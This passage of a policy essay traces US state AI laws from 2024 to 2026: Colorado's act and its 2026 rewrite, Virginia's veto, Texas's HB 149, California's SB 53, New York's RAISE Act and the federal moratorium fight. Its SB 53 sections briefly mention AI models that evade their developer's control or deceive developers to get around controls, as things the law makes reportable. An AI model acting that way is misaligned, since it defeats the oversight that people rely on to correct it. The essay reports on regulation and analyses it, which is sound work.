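The bills were alike because many of their sponsors had worked together. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose corporate members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, convened a "multistate AI policymaker working group" of state legislators. In his first Texas post, Ball wrote that the Forum had drafted the core of the bill. By February he wrote more cautiously that it was impossible to say who had led the effort. He noted that the Forum denied coordinating the bills, but that nearly every legislator on the group's steering committee had introduced one, often in identical language.

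This is good evidence that the bills share an origin, but not that the Forum wrote them or that its corporate members wanted them. Ball said he was not claiming that the members wanted them. State legislators often share drafts, and businesses that complain about a patchwork of state laws might prefer that they do.

The state legislation resembles the EU's AI Act. The EU act exempts systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" or detect deviations from earlier decision-making patterns, and Colorado's act has both exemptions in nearly the same words. Virginia's bill had all four of the EU act's exemptions. Covington described the Texas draft as modelled on the Colorado and EU laws.

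The American bills went further than EU law in one respect. The EU's "fundamental rights impact assessment" applies mainly to public bodies, lenders and insurers, so ordinary private employers don't have to write one. Under Colorado's act, most employers with 50 or more staff would have needed an impact assessment to use AI in hiring.

### Virginia, March 2025

Virginia's HB 2094 was milder than Colorado's act. Its text covered only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them, so it probably would not have covered a general chatbot used to rank résumés. The attorney general would have enforced the bill, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*. Ball had written a week before final passage that anyone could sue under the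 bill, which does not match Greenberg Traurig's account.

Business groups asked Youngkin to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained that it gave small businesses no explicit relief. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators, wanted the state to rely on existing consumer and discrimination law. R Street Institute's *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* had already argued that Virginia was copying a failed European model. R Street repeated this argument in a letter to the governor, which the Washington Examiner reported in *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*.

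Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March. His message, Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), is only six short paragraphs long:

| Argument | Who had made it | In the veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance would burden small firms most | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress | Yes: an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" |
| Existing laws already protect people | Ball, ALEC Action, Chamber of Progress | Yes: "many laws currently in place" |
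| The bill would harm innovation and growth | All of them | Yes, at the most length |
| It copied European regulation | Ball, R Street Institute | Absent |
| It would cost $290 million | Chamber of Progress | Absent |
| Nobody could tell which uses it covered | Ball | Absent |
| It came from a multistate working group | Ball | Absent |

Every argument in Youngkin's message was also in business groups' letters and articles, and he used none of Ball's most distinctive arguments. The message therefore gives no sign that newsletters influenced him. They could still have had an indirect effect, since Ball and the lobbyists were reading and repeating many of the same arguments.

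Some consumer advocates also welcomed the veto. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) said the bill had so many loopholes that it would have been almost meaningless in practice. Business groups had already won a narrower bill than Colorado's, but the concessions lost the bill allies and did not win the governor's signature. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025) noted that Youngkin had rejected a bill widely seen as friendlier to business than Colorado's.

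### Texas, from HB 1709 to HB 149

Capriglione replaced his own bill on 14 March 2025. The first version had become the most closely watched AI bill in the country, according to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). The new one, HB 149, kept the name and dropped most of the contents:

| Subject | HB 1709 | HB 149 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to avoid it, whether or not anyone intended it | Ban on systems meant to discriminate; an unequal effect is not enough to prove intent |
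| Paperwork | Reports, risk policies and impact assessments | None of these for private businesses |
| AI council | Could issue binding rules | Advisory |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, state agencies and the council | Mainly the attorney general |

DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) identified the law's higher standard of intent and its safe harbours as concessions to innovation. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* still called the law far-reaching because it gave the attorney general broad investigative powers. According to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Abbott signed it in June while Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws, and Capriglione contrasted it with Colorado's act.

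The rewrite, HB 149, closely follows Ball's January criticism. He had written that the paperwork would have little point if the law required proof of intent. HB 149 required proof of intent and did not include the paperwork. He had also attacked the council's power to make rules, and the rewrite removed that power.

There is a little direct evidence that legislators saw Ball's work. A reader reported on Hyperdimensional that he had sent the January post to his state senator, Lois Kolkhorst, and that her office replied that she "appreciates Dean Ball's analysis". The exchange is unconfirmed, and legislators' offices routinely send constituents polite replies. HB 1709 also died in the House, so Kolkhorst never voted on it. Industry had been advising Capriglione since before he published a draft. The new Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation gave Capriglione, a Republican, another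 reason to retreat, and Ball had warned in January that the bill clashed with Republican priorities. Ball's posts may have helped make HB 1709 notorious, but the sources don't show that they caused the rewrite.

### Connecticut

Connecticut's Senate passed a similar bill, SB 2, in 2024 and a weaker one in 2025. Governor Ned Lamont opposed both as bad for the state's economy, and the House did not vote on either. His opposition is enough to explain why they failed. Ball mentioned the bills only briefly, and there is no evidence that a newsletter influenced Lamont.

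The state did pass an AI law in 2026. Its duties began to apply on 1 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Among other things, employers that announce mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI played a part. Legislators found this disclosure rule easier to agree on than a duty to prevent bias.

### Colorado rewrites its law

When Polis signed the act in 2024, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and asked the legislature to simplify it before it took effect in February 2026. After months of work, a state task force reported in January 2025 that its members agreed on a few minor changes but were in "firm disagreement" on the definition of a substantial factor, which Ball noted with some satisfaction. Legislators could not settle the matter either, so they postponed the act until 30 June 2026.

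In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's 2024 AI law. Musk had disagreed with Ball by supporting SB 1047, but both opposed the Colorado law. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Less than three weeks later Polis signed a replacement, which had "broad bipartisan support", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both acts.

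The new text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It changes most of what the Denver company would have to do:

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI output assists in the decision and could alter it | AI output is more than a minimal factor and does affect the outcome |
| Preventing discrimination | A separate duty of reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
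| Notice beforehand | Normally sent to each applicant | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | A description of the AI's role within 30 days; correction, and human review where commercially reasonable, on request |
| Risk programme and impact assessment | Required, with an exemption for some small firms | Not required |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence that the business had to prove | Usually 60 days' warning, until 2030; none for knowing or repeated violations |

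The legislature thus accepted the critics' argument that existing law should decide what counts as discrimination, and the consumer groups' argument that people need to know when software has been used to judge them. If a victim sues under the state's discrimination law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift the blame for its own conduct.

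The new act expressly excludes several of Ball's hiring examples, including advertising and routine scheduling. It also excludes using a tool only to summarise or organise information for a person to review, so a chatbot that only summarises résumés is generally not covered. In February 2025, Ball had asked whether filtering résumés with ChatGPT was a substantial factor in a decision, and answered, "Maybe!" Under the new act, a chatbot that ranks applicants is covered if the ranking affects who gets an interview. Small firms have no exemption, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out, so the Denver company still has to give notices and explanations.

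These exclusions address complaints that Ball had made publicly and businesses had made directly to the legislature. In December 2024 BSA, the software industry's trade association, submitted *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a marked-up copy of the 2024 act that is still on the legislature's website. No comparable document shows that a newsletter's wording reached the drafters. The lawsuit, the approaching deadline and Polis's dislike of the original act probably mattered more than either the newsletters or the businesses' complaints.

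The argument has since moved to the attorney general's rules, which must be ready by 1 January 2027. When a hearing was held on 26 October 2026, both sides were still unhappy with the draft. EPIC and two other consumer groups wanted stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that Crenshaw said would not bind it later. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The legislature did budget $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming that the attorney general would need four-tenths of one additional employee.

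## 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

While other states argued over Colorado-style bills, Scott Wiener introduced another frontier AI bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It began as a modest proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37–0. In June, the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published their recommendations, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around those recommendations. The same month, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which kept more of SB 1047 than SB 53 did.

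Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, but only after legislators had agreed to replace much of its text with California's.

### What the experts recommended

The group, which Fei-Fei Li led with two others, released a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version on 17 June. The report endorsed no bill, but staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted it at length when analysing SB 53 in July.

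The group wanted developers to disclose the risks they found in their models, what they did about them, and why they thought a model was safe enough to release. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. But it did not think disclosure was enough, because developers do not fully understand their own models. It also called for assessments by independent outsiders. Commenters on the draft had warned that such assessment was immature, with no agreed standards and poor access to the models.

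The group suggested requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also pointed out that existing whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. An employee who sees a company break its own safety policy by releasing a model may have no illegal act to report, so the group suggested protecting good-faith reports of risk more broadly.

It also said that no single threshold was adequate. It suggested that training compute might work best as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look, and that governments should be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value.

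Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that these recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, although the group had hardly discussed legal liability. Both the recommendations and SB 1047 included published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside checks. Only SB 1047 included a duty of care, which its opponents had fought much harder than the other provisions.

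### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced by the legislation archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

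Only the computing a developer used itself counts toward SB 53's threshold, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is outside the law unless its own work reaches 10^26 operations. SB 53 has no separate rules for derivative models, a subject that had taken up much of the argument over SB 1047.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things:

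- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Ball's 2024 examples, in which a hacker uses an email or instructions written by a model, would not count under the second item, however much damage followed, because a human directs the attack. The July draft covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", but the final text does not.

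Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must describe their approach to ten subjects, including how they decide that a model has become dangerous, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage risks from using their own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text appears to allow a company to relax a rule and release a model under the relaxed rule before explaining the change.

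Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model, with basic facts such as its intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July draft had also made any unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable. Under the final text, if a foreign government quietly copied a company's weights, the company would not have to report the theft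 as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt.

The new whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. The July draft had protected all employees and some outside contractors. Other staff still have California's general protection for reporting lawbreaking, which now covers more because a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. SB 53 therefore partly closes the gap the expert group had found.

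Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause applies only to *large* frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations must report incidents, but it can't be fined under that clause for failing to do so. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
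|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Liability for harm | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could sue for damages | None added |
| Before training | Safety protocol, security and shutdown capability | No separate duties |
| Release | Banned if it posed an unreasonable risk | No ban; a report on or before release |
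| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controlled | None |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Penalties | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent; only for harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, shown in the last row. It lets the state fine a large developer merely for failing to publish its framework, and Anthropic had wanted this in 2024.

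### How the audits came and went

The July draft did not require audits. The privacy committee added an audit requirement starting in 2030. In support, its staff wrote that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty.

Staff also cited New York, calling third-party audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the RAISE Act and SB 53. They were relying on an earlier print of the RAISE Act, which their footnote links to. The text that New York's legislature passed had neither an audit requirement nor the whistleblower clause that staff attributed to the Act. The mistake probably made little difference, since the expert group also favoured outside assessment, but changing versions had misled legislative staff as well as newsletter writers.

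Legislators dropped the audits in late August. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, from the $100 million the committee had set in July. Transformer wrote that enforcement was now more "trust" than "verify". That is fair, because a company's framework has to cover its use of outside assessors, but can do so by saying that it rarely uses any. The amendments of 5 September then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

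### Which objections from 2024 it answered

In July, committee staff proposed that SB 53 require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, and stressed that "unlike SB 1047" the bill would not require them to have that ability. They added that nobody can shut down an open-weight model once it is outside its developer's control, a point open-source developers had been making for a year. The final text dropped the proposed disclosure requirement.

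Staff justified the revenue threshold as a way to avoid burdening startups, and cited a proposal Anthropic published on 7 July. Wiener's office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". By September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were calling the bill "very light-touch".

These statements show that the drafters knew the 2024 objections and meant to avoid them. The statements credit the expert group and Anthropic, but no newsletter. Ball, Howard and Chau had all made some of these objections, but so had much of the technology industry by the time of the veto.

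Newsom's office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), called the law "responsive to the recommendations" of the group he had appointed. The law therefore addresses his complaint that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis". His other complaints apply about equally to both bills, because SB 53 still selects models by training compute, leaves out small specialised ones and takes no account of where people use a model. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law.

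Newsom had also called adaptability "critical", but SB 53 is less adaptable than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the computing threshold. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to enact them. The two bills differ most in how much they require of companies, which fits the view that Newsom worried mainly about California's industry in 2024.

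### Ball and other critics on SB 53

Ball had left the White House in August and revived Hyperdimensional. In *What's Up With the States?* (2025), dated 21 August, he still worried about the "torrent" of state AI bills, more than 1,000 that year by his count. He was much less critical of SB 53, and put its chance of becoming law by the end of September at about 75 per cent. He told Transformer he doubted that disclosures about biological risk would make average Americans trust AI companies more, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

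Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) also quoted Ball as calling SB 53 and the RAISE Act "technically sophisticated". He meant that their drafters mostly understood what AI developers can do. This is narrower than an endorsement, but it is a large change from 2024, when he thought SB 1047 required assurances that nobody could give. The change was due more to differences in the bills than to a shift in his views. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its precautions and follow them, which is possible without knowing whether a model is safe.

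Andreessen Horowitz still objected to SB 53. The newsletter reported that Collin McCune, one of the firm's executives, warned that the bill "risks squeezing out startups". The bill's text does little to support his claim. A startup with modest revenue and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations does not have to write a safety framework. It has to publish a page of basic facts, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect its safety staff's right to speak up.

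Transformer found that companies were now complaining, mostly in private, about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The complaint about trade secrets is weak, because a developer may redact them if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

Free-market writers were divided. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the choice of disclosure over technical mandates. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted the expert group's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". That criticism is well founded, since the legislature adopted the group's ideas about disclosure but dropped the independent checks meant to make disclosure reliable.

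### The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote a stronger bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, as SB 1047 had. It also covered models distilled from these if their own computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

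The duties applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for these models. They had to publish a safety protocol, keep detailed test records, put "appropriate safeguards" in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They had to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the theft was evidence of an increased risk.

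The RAISE Act's strongest clause forbade large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused in the ways the bill listed. SB 1047 had contained nearly the same prohibition. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if no harm had occurred.

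Mowshowitz went through the bill's text in *RTFB*. He strongly supported the bill, though he thought it insufficient on its own. He found that it applied to only a handful of companies, and cited estimates by the research group Epoch that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

He misread the word "deploying", which he explained as giving outsiders access to a model. The bill defined it as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for developing that same model, evaluating models and complying with the law. The ban therefore covered more internal use than he told his readers. A company that kept a model secret and used it to write its own software would have been deploying it. Read literally, the definition also covered a company that used a model to help build the next one.

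He also called the RAISE Act "centrally a transparency bill", as he had called SB 1047. His list of what developers must do before releasing a model left out the duty to implement appropriate safeguards. He gave two sentences to the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, remarking that such models shouldn't be released. Few people would disagree, but a developer would want to know how a court would decide which risks were unreasonable.

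Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* also made the ban sound milder, by saying it applied when a company's own tests found an unreasonable risk. The clause did not mention the company's tests, so a developer whose tests had missed the danger could still have violated it.

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The bill let the attorney general choose whom to sue but not make rules, and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. Still, a company about to release a product might well give in to the threat of an injunction.

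### The campaign against it

Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 more on digital advertising. The network's campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, listed "myths" about the RAISE Act beside what it called facts, including the claim that the $100 million threshold covered a company's whole life and "all of the research" behind a model, so "every startup will eventually be covered".

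The first part is right, because the total had no time limit, but the rest is wrong. The bill counted only the computing cost of final training runs that produced frontier models, so it excluded salaries, experiments and failed runs. A startup could have spent $1 billion over its life on twenty models costing $50 million each, none of them distilled from a covered model, without becoming a large developer.

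The network also warned that the law would apply to distilled models costing just $5 million. But it covered such a model only if the developer had spent more than $100 million on final training runs for frontier models, so a company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distillation would have been exempt. Supporters overlooked this too. When Hochul later proposed dropping the distillation clause, someone close to the negotiations complained to Transformer that "they just let China off the hook", because the clause was meant to cover companies like DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models this way. The original text would not have covered DeepSeek unless it had spent more than $100 million on final runs for such models.

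Chamber of Progress called the RAISE Act an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Mowshowitz replied that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything. He was almost certainly right about direct duties, since perhaps one model in the world was above the computing threshold. Leaving New York would not have exempted an affected company, because the bill covered any frontier model deployed or operating there.

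In *New York needs balance in AI*, Marc Alessi wrote that the bill would force "significant new compliance burdens and costs" onto small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. The bill put no duties on those businesses, and his description fits Colorado's 2024 act much better.

### Hochul's rewrite

In early December Hochul sent legislators a version of the RAISE Act that replaced its entire text with SB 53's. Issie Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer with *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed it through its own sources.

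Lapowsky described the effects of the swap accurately, with one exception. She wrote that developers would have to report incidents only after harm had occurred. That is true of three of SB 53's four kinds of incident, but developers must report the fourth, deception by a model, even if no one has been hurt.

Legislators won back part of their bill before Hochul signed it on 19 December:

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
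|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, as in California |
| Unreasonable risk | Deployment banned | No ban |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the company handles risks |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; includes some near misses | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency; California's narrower list |
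| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Attorney general, with reports also going to the state's emergency services | New office in the Department of Financial Services, plus the attorney general |

The maximum penalties fell by 90 per cent. The revenue test also exempted companies with powerful models but no sales from the main duties. Transformer had cited Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as an example.

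Hochul did not publicly explain why the ban was removed. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reprinted, she called the changes "certain clarifications". She listed a duty to publish safety frameworks as an addition, although the June text already required developers to publish their protocols.

One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that a super PAC had "scared" Hochul. The PAC's funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it had just released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. But Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and her spokesperson said donations did not affect her decisions. The sources said Hochul's proposal went further than New York's technology lobby had asked.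 Hochul also had a simpler reason to copy SB 53, since the largest developers already had to comply with it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the result as harmonising with California's law instead of adding to a patchwork. The rewrite did answer that complaint about state AI laws. But Gluck (2026) noted in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, that the remaining differences still matter to companies that have to comply with both laws. A company could have 15 days to report an incident to California and three days to report it to New York.

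### The laws in 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but it does not require California to publish data on incidents or whistleblower reports until 1 January 2027. From then, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, as are summaries of internal risks. Outsiders can already check whether a company has posted a framework, but they can rarely tell whether the company follows it.

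In New York, Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new office will charge large developers for its running costs. It can also make rules, a power the June text did not grant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) called the office's authority "broad" and suggested that the department might try to lead on AI as it had on cybersecurity. The amendments made the bill lighter but gave the executive more discretion, which critics of the June version had warned about. The office's first annual report is due in 2028.

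## 2025 to 2026, newsletters and the push for federal preemption

While legislators in California and New York worked on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from enforcing such laws. They put a ten-year moratorium into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it. In November they failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The newsletter writers divided differently over preemption than they had over SB 1047, because people who agreed that a state bill was bad could still disagree about whether the federal government should block it.

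### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explained that this can happen when the two conflict or when Congress intends to occupy a whole field of regulation. Congress can also state outright which state laws it displaces, which lawyers call express preemption. Congress had passed no general AI law that state laws could conflict with, so anyone who wanted to override state AI laws needed an express provision.

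Congress can't order a state legislature to pass a law or refrain from passing one. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting. Riggs argued in *Moratoria After Murphy* that a bare ban on state AI laws would be constitutional, even though it looks similar. In *Murphy*, the Court accepted federal laws that give private parties a right to operate free of state rules, including the law that deregulated airlines. A court could read an AI moratorium the same way.

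An executive order, by contrast, instructs the executive branch and does not itself displace state law. The president can use one to tell the Justice Department to challenge a state law in court, or to tell agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them.

### From a "learning period" to a ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer first proposed a moratorium in a 2024 post on R Street's website, according to R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. On 21 September that year, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, The Washington Times (2024) carried a similar proposal, under which Congress could claim sole authority over interstate commerce in AI and then choose not to regulate it. The model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access that Congress later made permanent.

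Thierer used the same model when he took the idea to Congress. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) made his case to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025. In May, the committee's Republicans put a moratorium into their part of the budget bill. On 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill, Thierer testified that the moratorium would give innovators "some breathing space".

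The 1998 law is a weak precedent for the AI moratorium the House passed, which would have blocked nearly every kind of AI rule for ten years. The 1998 law dealt with only a few kinds of tax and at first lasted three years.

Under section 43201 of the bill, no state or local government could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, as Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quoted it. The definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to include ordinary statistical software that produces a score. The House text had exceptions for:

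- laws that mainly remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it
- general laws that treat AI like comparable systems
- reasonable fees that apply equally to other systems
- provisions that carry a criminal penalty

A state could therefore still have prosecuted people for sexual deepfakes and applied its ordinary discrimination law to an employer that used a chatbot, but it could not have enforced Colorado's 2024 act, or a law like SB 53, until 2035. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer stressed that states could still pass technology-neutral rules.

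### The Senate compromise and the 99–1 vote

Republicans chose a budget bill because it can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But Senate rules bar provisions from such a bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the ban a condition on broadband money. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Opponents feared that the wording also endangered the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, later wrote that vague drafting gave the provision a wider reach than Cruz's team admitted.

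On 29 June Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) described how the moratorium shrank from ten years to five and gained exceptions. The exceptions covered state laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of people's likenesses, but only if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Since any child-safety law that required changes to a chatbot would burden its developer, the exceptions might have protected very little.

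Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She warned that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, called the vote "a clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose a moratorium. But the margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision, because its supporters had nothing to gain from losing a vote on it after the compromise collapsed.

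### The patchwork and the "Sacramento Effect"

Supporters of preemption complained that state laws would create a patchwork of different rules for companies, and that a single large state would in effect write the rules for everyone. Thierer called the latter the "Sacramento Effect" in testimony to the House. Alliance for the Future, Brian Chau's organisation, argued in *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late* that states should not impose frameworks "that bind the nation as a whole".

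The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is in tension with the complaint about California's influence over other states. If developers everywhere follow California's rules, they have one standard to meet, even though people in other states had no vote on it. By copying most of SB 53, Hochul reduced the differences between state laws and increased California's influence.

AI Frontiers, a newsletter that opposed the moratorium, said it knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. It conceded that complying with multiple states' laws could be costly, especially for small firms. California and New York later set different deadlines for reporting incidents, which fits this account because a company can obey both laws by meeting the shorter deadline.

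Opponents asked what federal rule would replace the state laws. The Carnegie Endowment describes preemption as overriding state laws with national standards, and the moratorium contained none. AI Frontiers therefore called it "a prohibition, not preemption".

Gary Marcus opposed it too, as did Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) adapted an open letter first published in Marcus's newsletter. The letter's other signatories included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and James Maroney of Connecticut, who had all sponsored the discrimination bills that Dean Ball had been attacking in his own newsletter. Both sides of that dispute were now using newsletters to address Congress.

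Opposition extended well beyond the newsletters' readers. Tech Policy Press reported that 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. According to *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025), more than 140 organisations backed another open letter. In a May poll of 1,022 voters cited by Poynter (2025), 59 per cent opposed a ten-year moratorium. One of the poll's two sponsors was Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigns for AI rules.

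### More than 1,000 bills

Thierer supported the patchwork argument by writing that "over 1,000 AI-related measures" were pending. A week after the Senate vote, the law firm Goodwin repeated the figure in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), writing that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills."

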